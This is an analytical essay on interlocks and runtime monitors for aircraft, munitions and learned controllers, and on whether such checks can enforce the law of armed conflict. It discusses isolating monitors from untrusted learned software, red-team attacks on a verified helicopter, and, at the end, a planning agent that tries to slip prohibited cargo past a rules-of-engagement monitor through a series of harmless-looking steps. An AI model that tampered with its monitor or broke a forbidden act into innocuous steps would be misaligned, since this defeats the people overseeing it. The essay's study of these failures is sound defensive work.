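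Lockheed Martin helped develop the system and credits it in *Auto GCAS* with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. The head of the company's Israeli business gave the same figures as a minimum in December 2026, when he announced that Israel would fit the system to its F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, and the US Air Force Research Laboratory estimates in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* that the system can prevent 98% of these.

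The test record is more useful for estimating the failure rate than the number of saves, which can't give a rate because it leaves out any crash that the system failed to prevent. The U.S. Air Force reports 1,670 automatic pull-ups in 103 test flights, with no failures. By the rule of three, we can be 95% confident that at most about one pull-up in 560 fails, if the test conditions matched those in service.

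The developers required the system first to do no harm, second to avoid interfering with the pilot, and only third to prevent collisions. It therefore does not act during landing or aerial refuelling, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed. If it acted on data from a faulty navigation unit, it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

To decide how late an automatic pull-up system should act, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly towards the ground and start an aggressive recovery when they felt they had to. The developers used the results to set a limit of 1.5 seconds before the moment when a recovery would just scrape the ground. A pull-up that begins later than this limit does not count as a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have acted. One pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. Hobbs and colleagues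 contrast this with a lift door, where many false alarms are acceptable because people can take the stairs.

### Learned controllers under the same kind of guard

The US Air Force has also used neural networks in place of the pilot. In late 2022 it and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, installed AI software on the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16. According to the aviation news outlet The Air Current, the aircraft's "safety trips" monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, they disconnect the experimental controller, stabilise the aircraft and give control to a human safety pilot. This system dates from the late 1990s, and the developers left it unchanged when they added the AI. In September 2023 the software flew a mock dogfight against a human pilot. Bill Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, says that no test carried more risk than an ordinary F-16 flight.

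The tests have since become more ambitious. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* reports that in April 2026 an AI agent used live infrared data to intercept an airborne target. The school also tested new safety rules that keep autonomous aircraft within user-set limits. Military Aerospace's *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed* reports 27 intercepts in eight flights. Test pilots can still disengage the AI in work on missile evasion, according to The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026).

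The X-62A shows that old safety limits can protect an aircraft from a new kind of controller. But its last backup is a person in the cockpit, which a munition doesn't have. The 200 limits also cover only the aircraft's own flight, so an AI agent could intercept the wrong aircraft without coming near any limit.

Boeing and Collins Aerospace tried a similar arrangement on the ground. *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Based Aircraft Taxiing* (Cofer et al., 2020) describes an architecture, based on the 2017 edition of the ASTM standard, in which several different monitors guard a neural network that helps an aircraft taxi. In the demonstration, the system remained safe even when the network had defects. Taxiing is a favourable case because an aircraft on the ground can brake to a stop.

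### Keeping the monitor out of the software's reach

The safe-set argument fails if the learned software can overwrite the monitor's limits or use up the processor time the monitor needs. ASTM recommends partitioning, which divides the system into isolated parts, but as a best practice rather than a requirement.

The most direct way to isolate the monitor is to run it on its own processor, as with the fuze gates, but the extra weight and power may be a problem on a small munition. The alternative is to divide one processor into partitions. Hardware stops each program from reading or writing memory outside its own partition, and a schedule gives each program fixed slots of time. Software called a separation kernel sets up the partitions and allows only the messages between them that the designer has listed.

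Everything then depends on the kernel, so it has to be small enough to verify. The best-known example, seL4, has about 10,000 lines of code. Its developers spent some 20 person-years proving mathematically that the code meets its specification.

DARPA tested seL4 in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), on a Boeing helicopter that can fly without a pilot. *Hacker-Proof Code Confirmed* (Hartnett, 2016) describes the main trial, in the summer of 2015. Professional attackers had six weeks with the helicopter and began with access to one part of its computer system. They failed to reach the flight controls, although a similar team could easily have taken over the helicopter before the programme's changes. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein et al., 2018) describes a second test in 2017, this time in flight. Rogue camera software and a virus on a USB stick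 compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter continued to fly safely.

A deliberate attacker is a harsher test than a neural network that makes mistakes, because the attacker is searching for a command that gets through. Still, six weeks of failed attacks by one team would be weak evidence without the proof. The proof assumes that the processor works as its manual describes. Even with the proof, two partitions on one chip lose power together.

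Proofs of this kind are also becoming much easier to produce. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that the AI model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. Some of these proofs cover only inputs up to a set size, and none concerns a weapon. But a monitor is short compared with most software, so proving its code correct may soon be a smaller obstacle than specifying what it should do. Hobbs and colleagues quote the view that specification is arguably the biggest bottleneck in verifying autonomous systems.

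Partitioned copies of the same network can still make the same mistake. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that engineers use different algorithms or sensors to reduce such shared faults.

### Four conditions, applied to a munition

In each of these successes, engineers could write the hazard as a measurable limit, and the monitor had its own sensors, whose readings the untrusted controller could not alter. The system also had a safe state and enough time to reach it. A loitering munition meets these conditions for some hazards but not others.

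| Hazard | Measurable limit | Monitor's own sensors | Safe state | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 about to hit the ground | Height of the recovery path above the terrain | Navigation data and a stored terrain map | Climb with wings level | Yes, if the pull-up starts in time |
| Munition about to leave its area | Distance to the edge | A separate satellite receiver | A circle inside the area, while the battery lasts | Yes, from about 190 metres before the edge |
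| Munition diving after the operator cancels | Whether consent is still valid | A radio and clock in the gate hardware | Pull up and circle | Only until about 130 metres above the ground |
| Munition diving at the wrong vehicle | None | None that measures the error | Pull up and circle | Only until about 130 metres above the ground |

The F-16 meets the sensor condition with some qualification. AFRL notes that Auto GCAS relies on GPS and a digital terrain database. An unconscious pilot cannot corrupt either, but a map error could give the system wrong terrain data, and an opponent could jam GPS. Jamming is the main worry for the munition's area limit. Without position data, the monitor can no longer calculate the distance to the edge, and the backup can no longer correct its circle for the wind.

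The munition's safe state is also temporary. The munition can circle harmlessly over open ground until its battery runs low, and then it has to land or neutralize itself by destroying or disabling its warhead. Some defensive weapons have no safe state, because a ship that holds its fire against an incoming missile may be hit.

The final dive leaves the least time to cancel an attack. Suppose the munition is diving vertically at 50 metres per second and can turn with an acceleration of 2 g. It needs about 130 metres of height to pull out, which the dive covers in about 2.5 seconds. If the cancellation arrives less than 2.5 seconds before impact, the munition can no longer pull up in time to spare the target, although the fuze may still be able to block the detonation.

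In the last row of the table, the munition could pull up as easily as in the row above, but the monitor has no signal to trigger the maneuver. Height and distance are physical quantities, and an engineer can state in advance which values are dangerous, but no instrument measures whether a vehicle is an ambulance. A designer could use a second neural network as the monitor and abort whenever the two networks disagree. That might catch some errors, but the second network is also a learned component, and ASTM requires the monitor to be an assured function.

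## Which accidents does an interlock prevent, and how much risk does it remove?

An interlock can prevent an accident only if engineers can name, in advance, a condition that is true in correct use and false in the accident. Such a condition is easy to name for a warhead that explodes in its launcher, because a munition in a launcher has not accelerated. There may be no such condition for a munition that dives at the wrong vehicle.

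To find out what interlocks can do, it helps to sort accidents by the condition that separates them from correct use. Safety specialists usually sort failures in other ways, which are less useful for this purpose. *Safety in AI-Enabled Warfare Decision Aids* (Johnson, 2022) sorts the failures of AI aids for air defence by origin: a broken sensor or launcher, an error in the machine learning, a misunderstanding between operator and system, or an enemy attack. Slides from NDIA, an American defence-industry association, list the hazards of uncrewed weapons mostly by outcome, with "erroneous firing" and "erroneous target discrimination" as separate entries.

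| Accident | Condition that holds in correct use but not in the accident | Who sets the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion in storage or at launch | The munition has launched and flown far enough | The designer, once for the whole type |
| Firing into one's own ship or gun line | The barrel points away from the ship or the neighbouring guns | The designer or crew, for each ship or firing range |
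| Leaving the assigned area | The munition's position is inside the boundary | The crew, before each sortie |
| Continuing after recall | The operator's consent is still valid | The operator, during the sortie |
| Attacking the wrong object inside the area | None that a simple sensor can measure | Nobody |

Further down the table, someone has to set the condition later and with less time to check it.

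### Accidents with a condition to check

In October 1972 a shell exploded inside the barrel of an 8-inch gun on the American cruiser Newport News. According to *Turret 2 Explosion Detailed Report*, the shell held 21.3 pounds of explosive and had fuzes at both ends. Masterson, in *Gun Turret #2 Explosion Investigation*, adds that the blast ignited powder charges in all three hoists, though it was not clear how. Arming locks can prevent this kind of explosion if a fuze starts it, but not if the shock of firing sets off the main explosive directly.

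*Naval Ordnance and Gunnery*, a US Navy textbook, describes firing stop mechanisms that interrupt a deck gun's firing circuits whenever the gun points where a shot would endanger the crew or damage the ship. The gun can still move through the zone where firing is blocked, and separate stops limit its movement. The shape of a metal cam defines the zone, so someone has to plot, cut, install and check the cam correctly. Accidents have happened because crews cut the cam badly, misaligned it or let the mechanism fall into disrepair.

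Even a perfect cam protects only the ship that carries it. The Naval Safety Center's *Afloat Weapons Negligent Discharges* reviews nine near misses over three years in which US warships fired by accident or in an unsafe direction. The weapons ranged from machine guns to a Standard Missile, and none of the incidents happened in combat. Personnel mistakes caused all nine, and the weapons worked as designed. In some cases the crew had aimed correctly, but a last-minute setting or command then turned the weapon away from its target. An interlock could have blocked those shots only if someone had first entered the safe direction for that day's exercise.

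A far worse accident of this kind happened on 12 October 2007 at the Lohatla training ground in South Africa, where an anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers and injured fifteen. Early press reports named a computer fault as a suspected cause, and The Register's *Cannon runs amok, kills nine fleshies* (2007) raised the possibility of a software glitch.

Lekota (2007), then defence minister, gave parliament the official account in *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka*. Eight guns stood in a row, 20 metres apart, and fired at ground targets. Technicians had just repaired a stoppage in the gun at the right-hand end. When its crew resumed firing, the gun swung completely to the left and fired a burst along the row. Nobody had time to intervene, since the burst lasted either an eighth of a second, with 15 to 20 shots, according to Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical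 repairs* (2007), or two seconds, with eight shells, according to Engelbrecht (2008) in *Software acquitted*.

According to Semono (2008), in *Lekota*, a board of inquiry found a mechanical cause, a broken connection between a selector lever and the gearbox that turns the gun. The board found sheared pins in ten of the army's 48 guns of this type. A pin had also failed on a similar gun in another country, but the manufacturer had not told South Africa. Engelbrecht reports that the board and the police ruled out software and human negligence.

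In electric mode, a computer kept the gun's barrels within preset boundaries. That day the crews had chosen manual mode, which did not have this limit. They aimed each gun and then clamped the barrel, and Lekota mentioned no barrier in that mode other than the clamp. A cutout like those on ships, which senses the barrel's actual direction, should have interrupted the burst in either mode, whichever part had broken.

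Richard Young, the head of a defence technology firm, argues in Engelbrecht's article that there was negligence. Mechanical end-stops would have kept the gun within its arc and disconnected its power, and Young says the available information suggests they were not in place. Outsiders could not verify this because the defence force kept the completed inquiry report confidential, as Politicsweb's *Release Lohatlha Report* describes.

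The nearest parallel to a munition that leaves its area or flies on after a recall is an accident with a target drone. On 16 November 2013, controllers at Point Mugu in California flew a 13-foot drone straight at the cruiser Chancellorsville to test the ship's defences, and it hit the hull. Equipment malfunctions were the main cause, according to NBC 7 San Diego's *Human Error Contributed to Drone Crash Into Navy Ship*. The Navy's investigation report, published by USNI News (2014), also faulted the captain and three of the crew for doing too little to stop the drone, and the control tower for reacting slowly (Claims Journal, 2014). In principle, a simple device on the drone could have checked its distance from the ship and the state of its control link, and turned it away without waiting for anyone to react.

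None of these interlocks addresses the last row of the table. Janes reports that the cruiser Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 in December 2024, and arming locks and firing cutouts are not designed to detect that kind of mistake. The numerical limits for nuclear weapons and fuzes do not cover it either. They stop applying before a loitering munition starts looking for targets, so the munition can meet all of them however poor its recogniser is.

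### What a shared cause does to the arithmetic

For accidents that interlocks can prevent, the risk they remove depends on how often they fail together. If two interlocks each let a wrong command through one time in a thousand, and they fail independently, a wrong command will get past both one time in a million.

Now suppose that 5% of each gate's failures have a cause that defeats both gates, such as water in a shared connector or an error in the maintenance manual. Let $q$ be the failure probability of one gate and $\beta$ the proportion of its failures with a shared cause. The chance that both gates fail is then

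$$\beta q + \big[(1-\beta)q\big]^2 = 0.05 \times 10^{-3} + (0.95 \times 10^{-3})^2 \approx 5.1 \times 10^{-5}.$$

This is about 5 in 100,000, roughly fifty times the figure for independent failures. The next table gives the results for other proportions, and for three gates, assuming the shared cause defeats all three.

| Proportion of failures with a shared cause | Two gates: joint failures per million commands | Three gates: joint failures per million commands |
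|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0.001 |
| 0.1% | 2 | 1 |
| 1% | 11 | 10 |
| 5% | 51 | 50 |
| 10% | 101 | 100 |

When shared causes account for 5% of gate failures, a third gate prevents only one more failure in a million commands. The designer would prevent many more by keeping two gates and reducing that share to 1%, for example by giving each gate its own sensor and power supply. To bring the rate down to about two failures in a million commands, the share would have to fall to about 0.1%, and designers rarely have enough failure data to show that it has.

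The Lohatla guns show how common a shared weakness can be. Ten of the 48 guns had sheared pins, and an analyst who treated the breaks as independent would have badly underestimated the chance of finding two on the same firing line.

### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

Engineers can look for shared causes of failure in mechanical gates by tracing wires, materials and heat. In software, the shared cause may be a mistake that several programmers make separately. N-version programming was meant to deal with this. Several teams each write their own version of a program, all the versions run at once, and the system follows the majority. The expected gain in reliability depends on the assumption that programs written separately fail independently.

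In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. They used a small missile-defence program that reads radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Its specification requires the launch button to stay locked unless all the relevant conditions hold, so the programmers were in effect writing an interlock.

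Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a version of the program from the same specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random test cases before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 on a million more cases and compared the results with those of a "gold" program that had already undergone several million tests. They estimated that a million such cases could correspond to about twenty years of operation.

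Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced only about 126 such inputs. Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

The shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is valid in exact mathematics but can give wrong answers when a computer rounds numbers. More than one programmer forgot one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson could not attribute either error to the specification. The common faults in their preliminary analysis all involved programs from both universities.

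Knight and Leveson warn that their result may not extend to other programs. The versions were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the students had less than a year of experience outside their degrees. But the version by the most experienced real-time programmer also contained several of the common faults. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it.

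A later explanation is that some inputs are hard for everyone. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard and that two programs each fail on a tenth of these, and never on the others. Each program then fails once in a thousand inputs overall. If the programs are independent on any given hard input, the chance that both fail is

$$0.01 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 10^{-4},$$

a hundred times the $10^{-6}$ that multiplying their overall failure rates would give. The same could easily happen with two neural networks that check each other's targets. A truck half hidden by a tree at dusk is likely to be a hard image for both, even if different companies trained them.

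Separate versions can still make a system more reliable, and Knight and Leveson found considerable benefits on average in other experiments. But nobody can calculate the benefit for a particular system by multiplying the versions' failure probabilities. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot establish independence at very high levels of reliability, and that the subjective arguments for independence are too weak to make it an axiom.

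Cost used to limit the method as well. Language models have now made extra versions cheap, and The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people have begun to experiment with generating many programs from one specification. But versions from the same model may well share its blind spots, so they can't be assumed to fail independently.

### One complex channel and one simple one

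A complex program paired with a very simple safeguard is easier to analyse than two complex programs. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, took the idea from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim that they are free of errors. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler.

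Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. B is perfect if it will never fail because of a design fault, however long it operates. Nobody can be certain of that, so Littlewood and Rushby call B "possibly perfect" and give it a probability of being imperfect. Their argument has four steps:

1. Either channel can make the system safe, so the system fails only if both channels fail on the same occasion.
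2. A perfect B never fails, so a system failure requires B to be imperfect.
3. Assume the worst about an imperfect B, namely that it fails every time A does.
4. B's imperfection is a fixed fact about its design. Learning that B is imperfect therefore gives no information about whether A will fail on this particular occasion.

If $p_A$ is the probability that A fails on a given occasion and $p_B$ the probability that B is imperfect, it follows that

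$$P(\text{system fails}) \le p_A \times p_B.$$

The two probabilities can be multiplied here because one of them is the probability that B's design contains a flaw. Hard inputs make two complex programs fail together, but they do not make such a flaw more likely to exist.

Developers support an estimate of $p_B$ with evidence such as a simple design, a precise specification, a mathematical proof that the design meets it, and tests without any failure, rather than with a count of failures. A single failure in the final tests invalidates the claim, and the developer has to replace the whole channel. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between one in a hundred and one in ten thousand credible.

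In practice they add a term $C$ for causes that defeat both channels, such as a shared sensor or a misunderstanding of what the system has to do. With $p_A$ at one in a thousand, $p_B$ at one in a hundred and $C$ at one in 100,000, the bound becomes

$$C + p_A p_B = 10^{-5} + 10^{-3} \times 10^{-2} = 2 \times 10^{-5}.$$

If the developers improved both channels until $p_A$ and $p_B$ were one in 10,000, the product would fall to one in 100 million, but the total would stay at about one in 100,000 because of $C$. British nuclear regulators recommend against claiming a figure below one in 100,000 for common causes.

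An assessor's confidence in one channel can still depend on how the other performs. If A fails in tests, the assessor may wonder whether its developers understood the task, and then trust B less too. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues treat this as a separate problem that the product rule does not solve, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*.

### A perfect check of the wrong property

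For fuze and munition designers, the main problem is the meaning of "perfect". Littlewood and Rushby define it by the system's critical safety properties, and in their calculation they assume those properties have been chosen correctly. Engineers assess a real monitor's perfection against the property they designed it to check. If that property represents the danger poorly, a perfect monitor can still do harm.

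In May 1997, American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, went into a series of stalls and rolled faster than 40 degrees per second. The aircraft had a monitor for faults in one of its avionics buses, the links that carry data between instruments. The monitor's designers had considered a roll rate that high implausible, so the monitor treated any such reading as a sign of a faulty bus. It worked exactly as specified when it triggered a reset, which temporarily blanked the cockpit displays while the pilots were trying to recover.

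In February 2005, two of an Airbus A340's engines stopped over Europe although there was plenty of fuel in other tanks. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning computer discarded its alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms. They suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed among the tanks, which would have revealed the problem much earlier in the flight. A munition designer who let a recogniser with high confidence override a gate, to avoid blocking good attacks, would likewise make the safety device depend on the system it is meant to check.

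Littlewood and Rushby therefore exclude the choice of property from $p_B$. A rule such as "roll rate below 40 degrees per second" matches the danger well in some situations and badly in others. Engineers have to estimate how often it matches, much as they estimate the reliability of channel A, and a proof that the code is correct doesn't help with that estimate.

A developer might well prove that a loitering munition's area gate works correctly for every possible input, but the gate would still allow an attack on an ambulance inside the boundary.

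### What a near-perfect area gate leaves behind

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a recogniser produces a mistaken attack request once in 100 sorties, and that a tenth of these requests are for objects inside the permitted area. The only safeguard is an area gate, which lets through one in a thousand requests to attack objects outside that area.

In 10,000 sorties, the recogniser makes 100 wrong requests. Ninety concern objects outside the area, and the gate blocks nearly all of them (on average 0.09 get through). The other ten concern objects inside the area, and the gate lets them through, as specified. The result is about ten wrong attacks, or one in 1,000 sorties.

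More generally, let $p$ be the rate of wrong requests, $f$ the fraction of them that satisfy the gate's condition, and $g$ the chance that the gate passes a request it ought to block. The rate of wrong attacks is

$$R = p\,\big[(1-f)\,g + f\big] \ge p f.$$

Even with a perfect gate ($g = 0$), the rate cannot fall below $pf$. With the numbers above, the gate can make the munition at most ten times safer. An analyst who multiplied the recogniser's one in 100 by the gate's one in 1,000 would report one wrong attack in 100,000 sorties, which is a hundred times too low. Littlewood and Rushby's bound holds for the attacks outside the area, which the gate is designed to stop, but not for the ten inside.

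A second area gate with its own receiver would barely change the expected total, lowering it from 10.09 attacks to 10.00, because it would prevent only nearly all of the 0.09 outside the boundary. A gate can reduce the other ten only if it checks a condition that at least some of them fail to meet. The acceleration and safe-distance gates would not stop any of them, because the munition launched normally and flew far enough. A time limit would help only if some of the wrong requests came too early or too late.

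Extra gates also have a cost. Engineers call it a false release when a safeguard lets through an attack that it should have stopped, and a false inhibit when it stops one that should have gone ahead. If five independent gates each wrongly block 1% of proper attacks, together they block

$$1 - 0.99^5 \approx 4.9\%.$$

Beyond a certain point, the designer pays for more false inhibits and gets almost no reduction in false releases.

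The share of wrong requests that fall inside the area is probably higher than the assumed tenth. A crew sends a loitering munition there to search, so most of the objects its recogniser examines will be inside the boundary. If 90% of its wrong requests came from there, even a perfect gate would leave nine wrong attacks in 1,000 sorties and remove only a tenth of the risk. The gate would still be worth having, because it would block attacks outside the boundary, which could hit the munition's own crew or a town that nobody had considered when planning the mission.

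The recogniser's error rate is also unlikely to stay constant. *Weapons Systems Safety when Deploying AI Technology* (Berzins, 2021) observes that conventional risk analysis assumes a fixed probability for each hazard, although hostile action is far more likely in war than in peace. Opponents can also craft inputs that make a neural network misclassify objects, and the study found no reliable defence in the published research. If such deception tripled the rate of wrong requests inside the area, the floor on risk would also triple, even if every gate worked perfectly.

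Testing could support a floor of one in 1,000, since that would take about 3,000 sorties without a wrong attack. Littlewood and Rushby consider statistical testing feasible down to about one failure in 10,000, provided the test cases are representative and the testers can reliably tell right results from wrong ones. For a recogniser, the testers would need to know what every object really was.

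## Can an interlock check that a target is lawful?

An area gate lets an attack on an ambulance go ahead if the ambulance is inside the permitted area. To stop that attack, a gate would have to check the target itself. The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, defines which targets are lawful. An engineer can turn parts of that definition into fixed rules and build them into the munition, but the rest depends on what people are doing with an object and on what the attacker expects to gain by destroying it.

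### What makes an attack lawful

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that extends the Geneva Conventions:

- **Military objectives (Article 52(2)).** An attacker may target an object only if it contributes effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralizing it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.
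- **Surrender and wounds (Article 41).** Nobody may attack a person who is surrendering, or who is defenceless because of wounds or sickness.
- **Proportionality (Article 51(5)(b)).** An attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates.
- **Precautions (Article 57).** Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target and to limit civilian harm. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

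An object must meet both halves of Article 52(2) to be a military objective. This definition binds even states that never ratified the Protocol, according to the Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Definition of military objectives*. Jourdan argues that misuse of a hospital does not always make it a military objective, because some harmful acts contribute too indirectly to military action. When in doubt about an object, attackers must presume that it is civilian, as the Asser Institute's *Attacks against prohibited targets* explains.

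Suppose an army requisitions a city bus for one morning.

| Time | What the bus is doing | Likely legal position | Fact that decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:30 | Taking 40 soldiers to the front | Military objective by use | Who is aboard |
| 07:00 | Driving back empty to fetch more soldiers | Possibly a military objective by purpose | What the army intends |
| 07:30 | Carrying wounded soldiers to a hospital | Attackers may not target the wounded | Whether the soldiers can still fight |
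| 09:00 | Running its normal route | Civilian object | That the requisition has ended |

A camera above the road would record the same bus each time. The expected advantage also depends on what other transport the army has. Destroying the empty bus at 07:00 might delay reinforcements if the army had no other transport, but would achieve almost nothing if the army had fifty spare buses.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes this body of law, gives a similar example in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025). It observes that a requisitioned civilian vehicle is a military objective only while it is carrying soldiers to the front, and that destroying it at any other time is unlikely to offer an advantage.

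### Three reasons why the test is hard to encode

The argument against building this test into an interlock runs as follows:

1. The legal conditions depend on facts that no simple sensor measures.
2. Part of the test weighs one value against another.
3. A device that could handle both would itself be a complex recogniser, and would need the very assurance that the interlock was supposed to provide.

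Most interlocks measure a substitute for the condition that matters, which weakens the point about sensors. An acceleration switch, for example, detects acceleration rather than the launch itself. Good substitutes also exist for identifying some targets. The ICRC considers a merchant ship unlikely to trigger a weapon designed to respond to the signature of one type of enemy submarine.

The bus has no such substitute. An infrared camera might count forty warm bodies but could not show whether they were soldiers, evacuees or wounded. People are harder still to classify, because a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender can look to a sensor like one about to raise it. Some states treat a white flag as surrender and others as a request to talk. Legal protection can also depend on intent. In another of the ICRC's examples, a civilian who steals weapons from a base to sell them keeps legal protection,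 while one who steals them to help the enemy loses it for as long as the theft lasts. The argument about sensors is therefore strong for people and for objects that are military only because of how someone uses them, but weaker for tanks and warships.

The weighing of values looks easier to encode. Zurek, Kwik and van Engers (2023), in *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law*, turn the legal tests into formulas. In its simplest form, a proportionality rule would allow an attack if

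$$H \le pA,$$

where $H$ is the expected civilian harm, $A$ the expected military advantage and $p$ the most harm that the rule accepts per unit of advantage. A computer can easily make this comparison. But the treaty gives no value for $p$, so whoever chooses it has made the moral judgement for every later attack.

Measuring $H$ and $A$ is just as difficult. As Zurek and colleagues point out, all commanders would agree that five civilian deaths are better than ten, but they might disagree about whether the death of a health worker is worse than that of a farmer, or how to compare a museum full of art with an occupied hotel. The law allows for this disagreement because its test is only what a reasonable attacker could have concluded. Zurek and colleagues call valuing harm and advantage the main difficulty, and suggest either writing formulas for it or training a model on cases that people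 have scored. The second option would put a learned component inside the interlock.

Their paper also shows how easily a coded rule can go wrong. It measures civilian well-being $C$, which falls as harm rises, and permits an attack with expected advantage $A$ if $A \le pC$. As printed, the rule would block an attack because its expected advantage was too large, even if the civilian harm stayed the same. A reader can find this mistake with one line of algebra, but a similar mistake in a trained network could stay hidden until a trial happened to expose it. This is a good reason to write down as much of the legal test as possible.

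### A recogniser to check the recogniser

The third step leads to a regress. A rule such as "do not attack a civilian bus" is short and deterministic, but something first has to decide that the object is a bus and that it is civilian. *Model of a military autonomous device* assumes a function that separates lawful from unlawful targets, though it acknowledges that in practice this function would need sophisticated recognition. An interlock that relies on the munition's own recogniser repeats that recogniser's mistakes, and a second recogniser would itself have to be assured.

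Large language models, which a designer might propose for this check, can discuss the law of war in detail but have made errors in tests. In *WARBENCH* (2026), which tested military decisions in 136 scenarios, the best model scored 92.0% for legal compliance and a small model of the kind that could run on a portable device scored 31.0%. Disproportionate force accounted for 38% of the violations. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) tested 21 models on 519 questions based on American military doctrine and found systematic failures.

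Newer models may well do better, but tests of this size could not show that they do well enough. By the rule of three, a perfect result over 136 scenarios would still be consistent with a failure rate as high as about one in 45, and a perfect result over 519 questions with one as high as one in 173. Designers want an ordinary interlock to fail no more than once in a thousand times. The prompts also give the model its facts in words, whereas a munition would have to infer them from images.

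The regress applies only to a device that certifies targets as lawful, because its mistakes release attacks. A second network that can only block attacks is less dangerous. If it mistakes an ambulance for an armoured truck, the attack goes ahead as it would have without the second network. Suppose a recogniser causes nine wrong attacks in 1,000 sorties and the second network blocks three of them, leaving six. The designer could claim this improvement only after testing the two networks together, because both may misclassify the same images. The second network would also block some lawful attacks.

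### Arkin's ethical governor

The best-known attempt to encode the law came from the roboticist Ronald Arkin and his colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes their "ethical governor" as the system generally credited as the first to implement ethical machine reasoning. Arkin named it after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe speeds. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that carries it out, and works in five steps:

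1. The perception system labels the target, for example as an enemy convoy, and attaches a degree of certainty. The governor rejects the target if the certainty is below a threshold that someone set before the mission.
2. An evidence module turns sensor data, maps and intelligence into short statements, such as "target is within the kill zone" or "target is near a medical facility".
3. A logic program compares these statements with a list of prohibitions. Some come from the law of war. Others come from the rules of engagement, the orders that tell forces when they may fight on a particular mission. If any prohibition applies, the governor suppresses the attack.
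4. The program then looks for an order that requires the attack. If there is none, it also suppresses the attack.
5. A damage estimator searches through the available weapons and release points for the combination that would stop the target with the least harm. It blocks the attack if every option would do more damage than a table allows for a target of that importance.

The team tested this design in a simulator, with an uncrewed aircraft whose controller tried to attack every enemy it identified. In one scenario, enemy soldiers were at a funeral in a cemetery. The governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, a convoy stood between a hospital, a block of flats and a parked taxi. The governor found a release point for a guided bomb that would spare both buildings but might kill people in the taxi. It allowed the attack because the table permitted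 a low level of civilian harm for this target.

These results support part of Arkin's case. A program can apply prohibitions consistently, without anger or fear, and report which rule stopped an attack. It can also search more release points than a pilot would have time to consider. In the cemetery scenario, the deciding fact was a position on a map, which a fixed check handles well.

The simulator handled the harder part of the task by supplying a correct enemy label, and the weapons' damage figures and the table of acceptable harm were hypothetical. Arkin's team called it a major assumption that a machine could tell targets apart accurately in the confusion of war and measure its own uncertainty, though they believed this would eventually be possible. A certainty threshold does not remove the assumption, since a trained recogniser can give a wrong label a high score. If it labels a bus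 full of evacuees as an enemy troop carrier with a score of 0.97, the later steps will apply their rules correctly to a false label. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) makes the same objection to the governor, that someone or something has to classify the situation before any coded rule can apply.

*Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) raises another objection, based on logic. It constructs dilemmas in which a machine provably cannot meet its coded standards, beginning with goals that contradict each other. The objection is weaker against an interlock, because a device that can only block attacks can always satisfy its prohibitions by blocking. Arkin's governor also puts prohibitions ahead of orders to attack, so it blocks the attack when the two conflict. But the governor can change the weapon and the release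 point, which an interlock cannot do, so it would need more analysis.

### Rules of engagement as code

Later projects have mostly encoded narrower rules. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for language models that help military staff with planning. Its main example uses the rule that an aircraft carrying the protective medical marking may transport nothing outside its medical role. A planning agent obtains the marking, routes the flight across the front line, amends the free text of the cargo record to mention ammunition, and then asks to cross. Each step looks acceptable on its own, but the monitor combines the location, the history of earlier steps and the text of the record, and refuses the crossing.

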